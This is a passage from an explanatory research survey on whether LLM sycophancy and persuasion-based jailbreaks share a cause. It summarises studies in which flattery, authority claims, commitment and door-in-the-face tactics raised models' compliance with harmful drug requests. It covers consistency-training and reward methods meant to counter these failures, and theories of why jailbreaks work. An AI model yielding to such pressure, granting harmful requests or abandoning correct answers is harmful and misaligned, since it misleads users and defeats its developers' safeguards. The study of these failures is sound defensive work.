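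These rates include partial compliance, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that the models gave out more complete recipes. The 126,000 conversations also used just seven pairs of prompts, repeated with different substances and models. Running a prompt thousands of times measures the effect of that prompt very precisely, but seven pairs are a small sample of the ways to flatter someone or cite an authority.

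### What else the prompts changed

The case for parahuman behaviour holds only if the persuasive prompt and its control differ in social influence and nothing else. For several principles of persuasion, they also differ in other ways.

Unity is the clearest example. The prompts cast the model as a character in a short scene, and the person asking is either a stranger or the character's sister. For requests about one steroid, changing the stranger to a sister raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, according to Wharton's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. The character knows and presumably trusts a sister, so the change also affects how dangerous the request appears. The model is also describing what a person in a story would do. It may have learned that people are more open with their sisters and write the scene accordingly, without being swayed by family ties itself. Learning from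 human text could teach a model both to portray social influence and to yield to it, but only the second would explain why a model gives way when a user flatters it directly.

The authority and social proof treatments also give the model information. A request sounds more like legitimate study if it comes from a famous scientist or if many students supposedly make it. These claims are easy to invent, so a model shouldn't put much weight on them, but putting too much weight on them is partly a mistake about evidence. The geography teacher example raised the same difficulty for sycophancy.

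In the commitment condition, the model first fully answers an easier request of the same kind. That answer sets a precedent, and language models readily continue patterns in the preceding text. A person who keeps a commitment is usually trying to appear consistent, whereas a model might only be producing another answer in the same format. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could show the model the same earlier answer but attribute it to a different assistant. If compliance rose just as much, the precedent alone would explain the effect.

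In the reciprocity prompts, by contrast, the treatment and the control are too similar. In both, the user has given the model notes, and the treatment only makes the notes sound like more work. The 7-point rise therefore measures the effect of making a favour seem more laborious. The effect of receiving any favour at all could be larger.

The seven principles include neither threats nor distressed pleas. People in books and online respond to threats in many ways, such as giving in, refusing on principle or calling the police. Using the parahuman account to make a firm prediction about threats therefore requires first working out which response is most common in the training text.

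### Other wordings and another technique

Meincke and colleagues warn that their table isn't a ranking of the principles, because the effects vary with the wording. Geng, Abend and colleagues tested far more wordings in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (2026). They gave five models pairs of harmless but contradictory instructions, such as to argue that remote work raises productivity and to argue that it lowers it. Given only the instructions, the models usually tried to follow both. The researchers then put one of 400 cues, averaging eight words, before the second instruction, or nonsense text of similar length as a control.

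The cues made the models follow only the second instruction 43–233% more often than the nonsense text did, depending on the model. This is useful evidence for the parahuman account, because the instructions were harmless and refusal training played no part. The five models also largely agreed on which of 13 strategies worked best (their rankings scored 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). The account would predict this agreement, because developers train their models on similar human text.

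But the order was quite different from Wharton's. Reminding the model of past favours was among the strongest strategies, and appealing to what others do was among the weakest. The effects also varied a lot between cues within the same strategy. Blunt commands, such as telling the model to make the instruction its sole focus, were among the strongest too. Developers train assistants to obey commands, so the similar rankings could come from similar instruction training. Following the cue in this test may not be a mistake, since a user who calls one of two conflicting instructions urgent has given some indication of which one matters.

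Burton (2026), in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, reports that in simulated conversations between AI agents, those with lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests, a further sign of deference.

The door-in-the-face technique, which is outside the seven principles, gives a harder test. A person asks for something large, gets a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. In the original field experiment with people (Cialdini et al., 1975), this raised agreement with the smaller request from 16.7% to 50%. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tried the technique on nine models. The small request was for an opinion about which institution of some type best fitted an accusation. The large request was to rank all the institutions of that type, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone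 who disagreed a fool.

The results depended on the model. After refusing the large request, Claude Opus 5 granted the small one 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. Three other Anthropic models also became more compliant. But compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 15.5 points in GPT-5.6 sol and by 16 points in Claude Haiku 4.5. The nine models included all three from the *PNAS* study, none of which showed a significant gain. If copying human text were the whole explanation, it would be odd for one of the best-documented techniques for influencing people to work on some models and have the opposite effect on others.

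All nine models did show one part of the human pattern. Compliance was always higher after the model had refused a larger version of the same request than after it had refused an unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. Models may therefore share a general response to concessions, which each company's training then strengthens or masks. The technique also failed to raise compliance significantly on requests from public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused. Most of these asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Opus 5's compliance on the benchmark requests fell by 13.3 points. Jordan's positive results therefore concern opinions, which are very different from the drug requests in the Wharton study.

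In the same experiment, compliance with the small request fell in all nine models, by about 18 points on average, when they first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. The commitment effect, in which an earlier answer makes a model more willing, therefore probably depends on that answer being the same kind the user wants next.

### Models that notice the tactic

The *PNAS* study found that the models' reasoning sometimes identified the persuasion attempt. In one example from the liking condition, the reasoning included "The user is trying to butter me up." Meincke and colleagues see a parallel with people, who also become harder to persuade when they recognise a tactic. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance rates "plummet" when newer models detect a tactic. To avoid detection, the researchers made their prompts subtler, for example by hiding signs of time pressure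 among dull technical details.

This reply is partly convincing, but it makes the account harder to test. If giving in and rebelling are both humanlike, almost any result would fit. The account needs to predict which response will occur, and researchers could make that prediction if they separately measured whether models detect the tactic. Jordan's results suggest that detection isn't the only reason tactics backfire. None of the 5,400 replies after a refused large request mentioned a persuasion tactic, even from models that became less compliant, though a model might notice a tactic without mentioning it.

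Because the prompts needed to be subtler, the 16-point rise measures the effect of persuasion that specialists adapted to the models. A typical user's flattery might do less, or even harm the user's chances.

Because persuasion still worked on the reasoning models, Meincke and colleagues also suggest that the weakness lies in patterns absorbed during training, below the level of explicit reasoning. However, they tested all three models only with reasoning switched on, so the study can't show how much reasoning helped. The effect was smaller than in 2025, but the models and the requests had also changed.

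Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that a model was more likely to comply when told that a survey of people favoured complying, while a survey of AIs had no effect. A model that had learned from human text to follow human crowds might well behave this way. But the social proof prompts in the 2025 study cited other language models, and raising the share that had supposedly complied from 8% to 92% increased GPT-4o mini's compliance with the drug request from 1% to 17.5%. Newer models may differ, or the wording may have mattered again.

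### Predictions that differ from the ratings view

The two views overlap, because Meincke and colleagues also argue that human raters reward polite and cooperative answers, which further trains models to bend to social pressure as people do. The views differ on what would happen if preference training were perfect. A weakness caused by ratings should largely disappear, but a habit learned from human text would persist unless developers trained it out.

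The parahuman account therefore predicts that base models should be somewhat susceptible to influence before any preference training. The evidence from sycophancy is mixed, since Gupta and colleagues' base models mostly ignored misleading cues while those of Yang and colleagues often gave way to factual pushback. Persuasion attacks are harder to test on base models, which haven't yet learned to refuse. Researchers could instead have a base model continue written dialogues in which one person asks for something another is reluctant to give. If adding a favour or a shared family tie multiplied the odds of agreement about as much as it does in the finished model, that would be strong evidence for the account. If it made no difference, the susceptibility would have to come from later training.

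If models copy how people yield to influence, the effects should also be roughly as large as they are in people. The 2025 effects were far too large, at about ten times what is typical in social science by the researchers' own estimate. For the lidocaine request, citing a famous expert raised compliance from 4.7% to 95.2%, which multiplies the odds by about 400. No plausible habit of deference in human writing is that strong. The 2026 effects were closer to those in people. Persuasion multiplied the overall odds of compliance by 1.9, compared with 1.46 for the door-in-the-face technique in a review of human studies that Jordan cites.

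This resemblance is weak evidence, though. The human figure is for a different technique, and the Wharton researchers chose substances for which persuasion could change the models' responses. Also, 500 people in a study differ in temperament and experience, while 500 runs of one prompt on one model differ only through the randomness in how it picks words. If a cue shifts that model from probably refusing to probably complying, nearly all the runs change together, which can make an effect look very large.

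A better test would compare cues that please the user with cues that don't. If the ratings view is right, pressure should work when a refusal would seem cold or disappointing. On the parahuman account, a cue can work without affecting anyone's feelings if people in the training text tend to give way to it. The *PNAS* results slightly favour the parahuman account, because commitment had the largest effect and praise one of the smallest. But the commitment prompts also set a precedent, a different compliment might have worked better, and flattery strongly increases sycophancy in other experiments.

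Neither Wharton study measured sycophancy, so their results don't show whether the persuasion principles that get models to grant harmful requests also get them to accept false claims. Researchers could test this by adding the same appeals to factual questions that the models answer correctly when asked plainly. If a habit learned from human text causes both failures, an appeal to authority or a shared family tie should make models abandon correct answers more often, as well as grant more harmful requests. This should happen even in models whose raters never rewarded agreement.

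## The view that both are failures to ignore irrelevant cues

On this view, a model that gives way under social pressure already answers correctly, or refuses the harmful request, when a user asks plainly. It goes wrong when the prompt also contains something that should make no difference, such as the user's opinion or a role-play script. Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in October 2025. They say that the user's opinion draws the model away from the correct answer in sycophancy, and that the text wrapped around a harmful request draws it away from refusing in a jailbreak. They conclude that some alignment problems are better seen as problems of consistency than of finding the best response.

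*Position* (2026), which makes a broader case for training models to be self-consistent, expresses the requirement as an equation:

f(g(x)) = f(x)

Here x is the prompt without the cue, g adds the cue, and f(x) is the model's response to x. The model fails the requirement if g adds "I think it's Sydney" and the answer changes to Sydney, or if g adds a sad story to a harmful request and a refusal turns into compliance. The equation does not test whether f(x) was a good response.

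On this view, the weakness could still come from ratings or human text, but the model need not be trying to please someone or yielding as a person would. If this view is right, a claim in the prompt should sway the model even when the claim isn't the user's or the user will never see the answer.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested both predictions on four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave the models multiple-choice questions along with a claim supporting a wrong option, and varied who made the claim. The models followed apparently credible outside sources far more often than they followed the user. They then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect in both cases.

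This is good evidence that models don't agree only to win the approval of whoever is reading, at least on factual questions. It is weaker evidence against the ratings view, because a habit that training once rewarded could persist even with no one to please. An unsupported claim also influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

### Training a model on its own clean answers

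If a model behaves well on clean prompts, it can supply its own training data, and nobody has to write the ideal response. Irpan and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. One works on the model's output, and they took it from earlier work by Chua and colleagues, who called it bias-augmented consistency training. It has three steps:

1. Give the original model the clean prompt and save its response.
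2. Add a cue to make the wrapped prompt.
3. Train the model to give the saved response to the wrapped prompt.

The loss, which training tries to make small, is the usual one for imitating text:

output loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The saved response consists of the tokens (words or parts of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the wrapped prompt and the tokens before it.

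For example, a model replies "B" to the clean prompt "What is 2 + 2? (A): 5 (B): 4". The wrapped prompt starts with "I like answer A, but what do you think?" If this cuts the probability of "B" to 40%, the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. Training changes the model's weights to make "B" more likely, and the loss falls to about 0.05 when that probability reaches 95%. The same procedure works for a harmful request, where the saved response is a refusal and the cue is the jailbreak text.

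The training uses no answer key or written policy on refusals. If the developer changes the policy, the model's clean responses change with it, and the developer can generate fresh training data. Irpan and colleagues also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, on old sycophancy data with responses from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When trained on its own responses instead, it scored 89.1%.

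### Training the activations to match

The other method works on the activations. As a first check on whether this could help, Irpan and colleagues recorded a small model's activations on clean prompts and pasted them in while the model read the wrapped versions. The model then avoided sycophancy on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Pasting in a single layer's activations raised the share only to 65%, so the cue seems to act through many layers.

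Nobody can do this in ordinary use, because it would require knowing the clean version of every prompt. Activation consistency training therefore teaches the model to produce the clean activations by itself. Its loss is

activation loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h(wrapped) is the list of activations that the model being trained computes for one token at one layer, and h₀(clean) is the corresponding list from the original model, which stays fixed. The double bars with the square mean the squared distance between the two lists. The average runs over all layers and over the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share.

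In the arithmetic example, the shared ending is the whole question, "What is 2 + 2? (A): 5 (B): 4". Its activations differ between the two prompts because each token's activations also depend on the tokens before it, which in the wrapped prompt include "I like answer A". Suppose, to simplify, that each list of activations has only two numbers, and that at the final token the clean list is (0.2, 1.0) and the wrapped list is (0.8, 0.6). The squared distance between them is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. Training reduces this distance, together with the distances at the other tokens and layers. The model computes the first word of its reply from the activations at the end of the prompt, so if these match the clean ones closely enough, it should answer "B", even though the training never shows it that answer.

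The match may be incomplete even when the loss is zero, because the words "I like answer A" are still in the prompt and the model can attend to them while it writes.

### The same recipe on both failures

Irpan and colleagues applied both methods to five Google models, in separate experiments for sycophancy and jailbreaks. For sycophancy, they trained on questions that included a wrong suggestion from the user and tested on MMLU with similar suggestions. For jailbreaks, they wrapped harmful requests in role-play, added text before or after them, or hid them among innocent ones. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but complied with the altered version, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided sycophancy and the percentage of attacks that succeeded against it on ClearHarm, a set of plainly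 harmful requests.

| Model | Sycophancy avoided: before | After output training | After activation training | ClearHarm attacks: before | After output training | After activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 54.4 | 2.1 | 16.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.3 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 |
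| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |

The two methods worked about equally well against sycophancy on the Gemma models. Gemini was already fairly resistant and improved little, and its 0.7-point gain from activation training is within the margin of error.

Output training worked much better against jailbreaks than activation training. Averaged over ClearHarm and a second test set, it cut Gemini's attack success rate from 57.5% to 5.7%, while activation training cut it only to 38.1%. But output training also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. The share it answered fell from about 94% to 75.5%, compared with 88.3% after activation training. On one of the two sets of harmless requests, it fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in examples of such requests with proper answers would fix most of this. They also note that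 other training settings gave a milder trade-off.

Activation training matched output training on sycophancy but fell far behind it on jailbreaks, which would be odd if the two were the same failure. The gap may have a mundane explanation, since activation training covers only the ending that the clean and wrapped prompts share, which is very short when a jailbreak adds text after the request. However, a third method also had uneven effects. Irpan and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, to train Gemini to prefer its clean response over its wrapped one. This cut jailbreaks about as well as output training did, but it made Gemini more sycophantic, lowering the share of questions on which it resisted the suggestion from 86% to 73%.

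### Does success against cues point to social pressure?

These results show that the same training method works on both problems, but not that the problems share a cause. Each model learned to resist suggestions by training on one dataset and jailbreaks by training on another, and the method could work on two unrelated habits. A better test would be to train a model against one failure and measure the effect on the other. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports some transfer of this kind.

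Even a shared root needn't have anything to do with social pressure. Many of the jailbreaks in the experiments were technical tricks, with no flattery or pleading. Gautam and colleagues write the general aim of consistency training as making

E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))]

small, where τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting the same request x, f is whatever should stay the same, and d measures the difference. Nothing in this formula requires a cue about people. They applied it to attacks in which someone writes the first words of a compliant reply on the model's behalf, and to lists of harmless biographical facts that nudge the model into answering as a notorious dictator. They also applied it to phrases that reawaken bad behaviour from earlier training. Output training sharply reduced all three problems, and it stopped the prewritten openings from having any effect on their test set. A treatment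 that works on so many things can't single out flattery or authority as the cause.

Supporters could accept this and say that social pressure is one of many kinds of irrelevant cue. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) provides some support for that. One of its cues was a small square that marked the labelled answer in each worked example and then a wrong option in the real question. Gemma 2 2B switched to the marked option on 44% of the questions it otherwise got right.

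But if a single general weakness were responsible, training against one cue should help with the others. Gupta and colleagues trained two small models to resist a user's suggested answer, then tested them on five other cues, including the squares, a distracting fact and a planted earlier reply. In Gemma, output training cut the rate of following the suggestion from 49% to 12%, but the average for the other cues fell only from 55% to 42%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the suggestion's effect fell from 56% to 35%, while the average for the others didn't change and the effect of one of them, a distracting argument for a wrong option, rose from 51% to 74%. A method that rewards the model for choosing the cued answer equally often with and without the cue transferred better, though part of its advantage in Gemma came from a habit of answering D.

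The position of the cue also mattered. Training had always put the suggestion before the question, and when Gupta and colleagues moved it to the very end of the prompt, activation training removed less than a tenth of its effect. The models had apparently learned to discount a certain sort of remark in a certain place, which is much narrower than learning to ignore irrelevant cues in general. Varying the position during output training helped when the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, though in Llama it halved the benefit when the suggestion came at the beginning. These results come from models with 2 and 8 billion parameters answering with a single letter, and larger models might generalise better.

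### Consistently wrong

Consistency training copies the model's response to the clean prompt, whether or not that response is good. If a model grants a harmful request when asked plainly, output training will teach it to grant the wrapped version too. For this reason, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model had refused on the clean prompt.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested consistency training on models they had deliberately made sycophantic. They first trained the models on conversations in which users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. The models then also confirmed wrong answers, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Activation training raised sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. Output training raised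 it by 10 points on average, but the direction varied so much between runs that the increase could be due to chance. The same methods cut reward hacking, meaning tricks that earn a good score without doing the task, by 55.2 and 48.5 points respectively.

Africa and Mani say their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their own models' clean responses were often already sycophantic. This is a little puzzling, because the clean prompt in their example only asks for the divisor and contains no claim to agree with. However, they report that sycophantic responses followed a rigid template of validation and praise, which a model could produce even without such a claim. The risk seems smaller for ordinary assistants. Across the methods they tested, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but had almost no net effect in the versions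 Meta had tuned to follow instructions.

The models' average score for complying with harmful requests also rose, from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so the emphasis on consistency may not be the cause.

### Ignoring too much

A model could also learn to ignore things it should take into account, a possibility Irpan and colleagues raise themselves. Gupta and colleagues found that consistency training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of incorrect ones. They tested this on questions the models got wrong on their own, so following the correct suggestion would have helped. Using an answer key to correct the training targets mostly weakened the training and didn't make the models more selective about which suggestions they followed.

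This result is less damning than it looks, because "I believe the answer is B" gives no reason for B, and a model can't tell from those words whether the user is right. The training is designed to make the model ignore the remark whether the user is right or wrong. How much a person's unsupported word should count as evidence is a separate question, but the model would clearly be wrong to ignore an actual argument or a document.

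Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured that directly in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. After a model's first answer, they either had the user push back without giving a reason or supplied a reference note. In one example, the model attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then corrects itself to Bruch after reading a note that mentions "Max Bruch's Violin Concerto No. 1". They then used direct preference optimisation to train four open models to keep correct answers under pressure. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pushback without a reason 32.9 points less often on a fact-checking dataset. But it also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when given a reference note, and 48.9 points less often when the user presented the same note as their own view.

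On questions about obscure people and things, the same training did no such damage, and made Llama both less yielding and better at using evidence. But for three of the four models, learning to resist pressure made them somewhat worse at updating on evidence in three of the four datasets. The fourth model, Qwen3, already resisted pressure well, and the training didn't improve it. Training on both skills together reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

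Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found a similar pattern in leading models that they hadn't trained. On a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. By the usual measure, Opus is much less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as reliable, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Opus therefore resisted suggestions in general and barely distinguished between a user and a reliable source. They also added instructions warning models against deferring to the user. The more these instructions lowered agreement with the user, the more they lowered agreement with reliable sources, with a correlation of 0.87 across the leading models.

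### Separating pressure from evidence

The way out of this problem is to be more careful about what counts as irrelevant. *Pressure, What Pressure?*, from April 2026, does this by varying pressure and evidence independently. Each question Q comes with two opposed pieces of evidence, C and C′. The user may add pressure P at one of three strengths, from a student's hunch to the certainty of a Nobel laureate. A model is *pressure-independent* if

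π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | no pressure, C, Q)

where π is the probability that it gives to each possible response. In words, if the evidence stays the same, pressure changes nothing. A model is *evidence-responsive* if

π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q)

so that if the pressure stays the same, different evidence leads to a different response. The paper counts a model as sycophantic if it fails either requirement, which stretches the word to cover stubbornness.

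Suppose the question is whether a town's new bus lane made journeys shorter. The evidence C is a survey in which the average journey fell from 30 minutes to 24, while in C′ it rose to 35. A user applies pressure by saying, "As a professor of transport, I can assure you that it made them shorter." Three models might answer as follows.

| Model | C, no pressure | C, professor | C′, no pressure | C′, professor | Pressure-independent? | Evidence-responsive? |
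|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | Shorter | Shorter | Shorter | Shorter | Yes | No |
| Pushover | Shorter | Shorter | Longer | Shorter | No | No |
| Sound | Shorter | Shorter | Longer | Longer | Yes | Yes |

The stubborn model would look perfect in a study that only measured how often the professor changed the model's mind, but it fails when someone replaces the survey. The definitions still leave a gap, because a model that always drew the opposite conclusion from the evidence would satisfy both. The training method narrows this gap by comparing each response with the model's own response to the same evidence without pressure. It therefore relies on the response without pressure being good, as Irpan and colleagues' methods do.

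### A reward with five parts

An ordinary reward model's single score can't show whether a bad response gave in to the professor or ignored the survey. *Pressure, What Pressure?* breaks the reward into separate terms. A small language model estimates the probability that a response agrees with a reference text, contradicts it or does neither. The main reference is b, the model's response to the same evidence without pressure.

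- Pressure resistance, Rₚ, is 1 minus the probability that the response contradicts b.
- Context fidelity, R꜀, is the probability that the response agrees with b.
- Position consistency, Rₛ, is the probability of agreeing with b minus that of contradicting it. It applies only when the evidence goes against the user.
- The agreement penalty, Rₐ, adds 1 if the response hedges to the probability that it agrees with the user's opinion.
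- Factual correctness, R_f, has the same formula as context fidelity and gives it extra weight on questions in mathematics and physics.

The total is a weighted sum of the terms, with the penalty subtracted. The next table scores three replies to the professor when the survey shows longer journeys. The probabilities are invented, the weights are all 1, and R_f is left out.

| Reply | Rₚ | R꜀ | Rₛ | Rₐ | Total |
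|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, journeys got shorter." | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.85 | 0.95 | −1.65 |
| "There's truth on both sides." | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| "No, journeys got longer." | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 2.84 |

Sticking to "shorter" scores poorly here because b changes with the survey. The vague reply contradicts nothing and still gets 0.90 for Rₚ, which shows that resistance alone isn't enough. But the penalty also applies when the survey supports the professor, so the correct reply, "shorter", loses 0.95 for agreeing with the professor. With similar probabilities, it still beats "longer" by 0.98 to 0.13, but the margin is much smaller than before.

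The training data consisted of 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, political science and general matters of opinion. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the responses it gave without pressure. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote four responses to each prompt and learned to favour those that scored above the average of the four.

### How well the reward worked

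Across seven models, the share of responses that kept their original stance under pressure rose after training from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions and from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual ones. These gains are small because the models rarely changed their stance in this test even before training. In the hardest case, where the professor contradicted the survey, Llama 3.1 8B kept to the evidence in 95.8% of responses to opinion questions after training, up from 89.7%. A model that gave the same answer regardless of the survey couldn't have done this while also scoring well when the survey supported the professor, because the researchers had selected questions where the two surveys led to contradictory replies.

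The effect was larger on a test by other researchers that didn't resemble the training. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, Llama 3.1 went along with it 55% of the time after training, down from 71.5%. Four other models also improved by 16 or 17 points, but they still agreed with the wrong answer more than half the time. The trained Llama was no steadier than before when users made an emotional appeal by stressing how much effort they had invested in an opinion. Training against claims of authority therefore didn't automatically make the model resist appeals to feelings, even though both are social pressure.

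The direct evidence on responsiveness is harder to trust. The paper's main measure of it rose in all seven models. The formula for this measure is an average of probabilities, which cannot be negative, but the paper reports a value of −0.78 for one stage of training, and an appendix describes the measure as a correlation. Removing individual reward terms had fairly specific effects, which somewhat supports the claim that responses to pressure and to evidence can be trained separately. For example, removing the position consistency term lowered measured responsiveness from 0.42 to 0.24 and barely changed resistance to pressure, although this result depends on the same questionable measure.

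So the reward plausibly answers the worry about stubbornness on questions that come with evidence. None of its tests involved harmful requests, where the equivalent of evidence would be context that changes how dangerous a request is. Gemini's refusals of harmless requests after output training may be the equivalent of stubborn answers. If so, the model had learned to refuse a certain kind of wrapping without checking the request inside it. A hospital's instruction that the chatbot is serving its pharmacists is a good reason to answer a question about lethal doses, while a user's unsupported claim to be a pharmacist is a much weaker one. Consistency alone is not enough to make a model heed the instruction and ignore the claim, because someone or something has to judge which of the two bears on the risk.

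## The view that they are separate failures

On this view, social pressure exposes two largely unrelated weaknesses. A model abandons a correct answer because it has low confidence in it or gives too much weight to what the user says. It grants a harmful request because its refusal training didn't cover the user's phrasing. The same sentence could trigger both failures, but a developer who fixed one weakness should not expect the other to improve.

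### Judging an answer and keeping a rule

Sycophancy is an error about what is true or wise, while a jailbreak gets a model to break a rule about what it may provide. To avoid sycophancy, a model needs knowledge of the subject and some sense of how far to trust what the user says, whereas resisting a jailbreak takes a sense of what someone could do with the answer. If a user praises a model's discretion and then asks it to work out a neighbour's daily routine for a "surprise party", the model might ignore the praise and still miss that a stalker would want the same information.

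The reverse also happens. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had users push eight recent models toward a wrong answer or a doubtful position over three turns. Some positions were personal choices that could affect the user's mental health. In 303 conversations the model offered crisis resources, which suggests it had detected signs of danger, but in 53 of them it still endorsed the choice.

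Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, compared the two tasks more directly. They first had users push seven models to abandon correct answers to exam questions. The same models then acted as customer-support agents whose policy allowed them to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Users without that confirmation demanded the change, using much the same kinds of pressure. Llama 3.3 70B gave up correct answers in 96–100% of conversations, depending on the kind of pressure, but never changed an address without confirmation in 960 attempts. Four other models also never broke the rule, including DeepSeek-V3.2, which had dropped correct answers in 55–97% of conversations.

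This is good evidence that a model can give way on facts and still hold firm on a rule. It is weaker evidence that the two behaviors are unrelated, because five models never broke the rule, which leaves almost no variation to correlate with their sycophancy. The rule was also very easy to apply, since the system message stated whether the user had passed the check. Models rarely give way on easily checked facts either. In Yang and colleagues' study, they adopted the user's wrong answer to simple factual questions in only 1.3% of conversations. So the difference may depend on how hard the check is, rather than on whether it involves a fact or a rule. Refusing to change an email address is also quite different from refusing to help someone make a weapon. Ministral 3B, the smallest model, did break the rule, and 45 of its 58 violations followed a claim of authority.

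A more general reply is that a model that falls for a persuasion attack refuses the same request when asked plainly, so the difference in knowledge between the two tasks doesn't explain why it complies. Defenders of separate causes can answer that the pressure may change how harmful the request looks. A sad story might make a dangerous question seem to come from a patient, in which case the model has misjudged the risk rather than given in to pressure. Much of the dispute depends on which of these happens, and attack success rates can't show which.

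### Jailbreaks without social pressure

Many jailbreaks contain nothing that would sway a person. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on defences, groups attacks into conversational attacks, attacks found by a search algorithm, and automated or structure-heavy attacks. A string of characters that looks like random typing can't flatter anyone, so social pressure doesn't explain why it works.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of these attacks and describes two ways in which refusal training can fail. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. For example, the prompt might tell the model to open its answer with a cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model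 follows it. In ordinary text a refusal almost never follows such an opening, so the model goes on to answer.

The second is *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns many abilities from its training text, and refusal training covers only a small part of them. For example, the model might be able to read an unusual encoding but never have been trained to refuse requests written in it.

Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models in early 2023. The attacks succeeded on all 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety testing. One attack on GPT-4 stopped working when the researchers replaced its agreeable opening with a plain greeting, which supports their account of how it worked.

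Later work has mostly refined this account. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) extends it by examining which domains of language each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that compound attacks, which combine techniques a model can resist one at a time, provide evidence for mismatched generalisation.

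There is also evidence that jailbreaks themselves have no single cause. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations and predict whether an attack will succeed. The researchers took ten kinds of attack, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth. Mean accuracy was typically under 70%, and the probes often did worse than guessing. If successful attacks all worked in the same way, a probe trained on nine kinds should have done better on the tenth.

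Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, disagree that failed generalisation fully explains jailbreaks. They found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer between two models if they represent harmless prompts in similar ways. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent context. Such a flaw could in principle also cause sycophancy. But two models with similar representations would probably also generalise their refusal training in similar ways, so the finding doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

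Supporters of a common root can reply that their theory only needs to explain persuasion attacks, so they don't have to show that flattery and scrambled text work alike. Their theory is also partly compatible with the competing objectives explanation. Sycophancy can be described as a conflict between helpfulness and accuracy, and a persuasion attack as a conflict between helpfulness and safety. If social pressure gives helpfulness more weight in both conflicts, the two failures share a root, much as the ratings view proposes.

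Mismatched generalisation is the serious rival to the social-pressure explanation because it could also explain persuasion attacks. Refusal training may have included few harmful requests accompanied by an emotional plea, in which case the plea would work for the same reason as the encoding. The Wharton group's first study gives this some support, because control text without flattery was enough to get GPT-4o mini to grant the lidocaine request. Researchers could test the idea by wrapping the same requests in unusual but unemotional text, such as a long note about office stationery, and comparing the result with a plea that is equally rare in the refusal data. If both worked equally well, social pressure would add little to the explanation.

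### When giving way is reasonable

The last argument is that some of what researchers call sycophancy isn't a failure, because a user's opinion can be evidence, like the geography teacher's.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model is 60% sure of A. A user who is right 80% of the time on such questions says B. If B is true, the chance that the user says B is 80%, and if A is true, it is 20%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B is now

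P(B | user says B) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 73%

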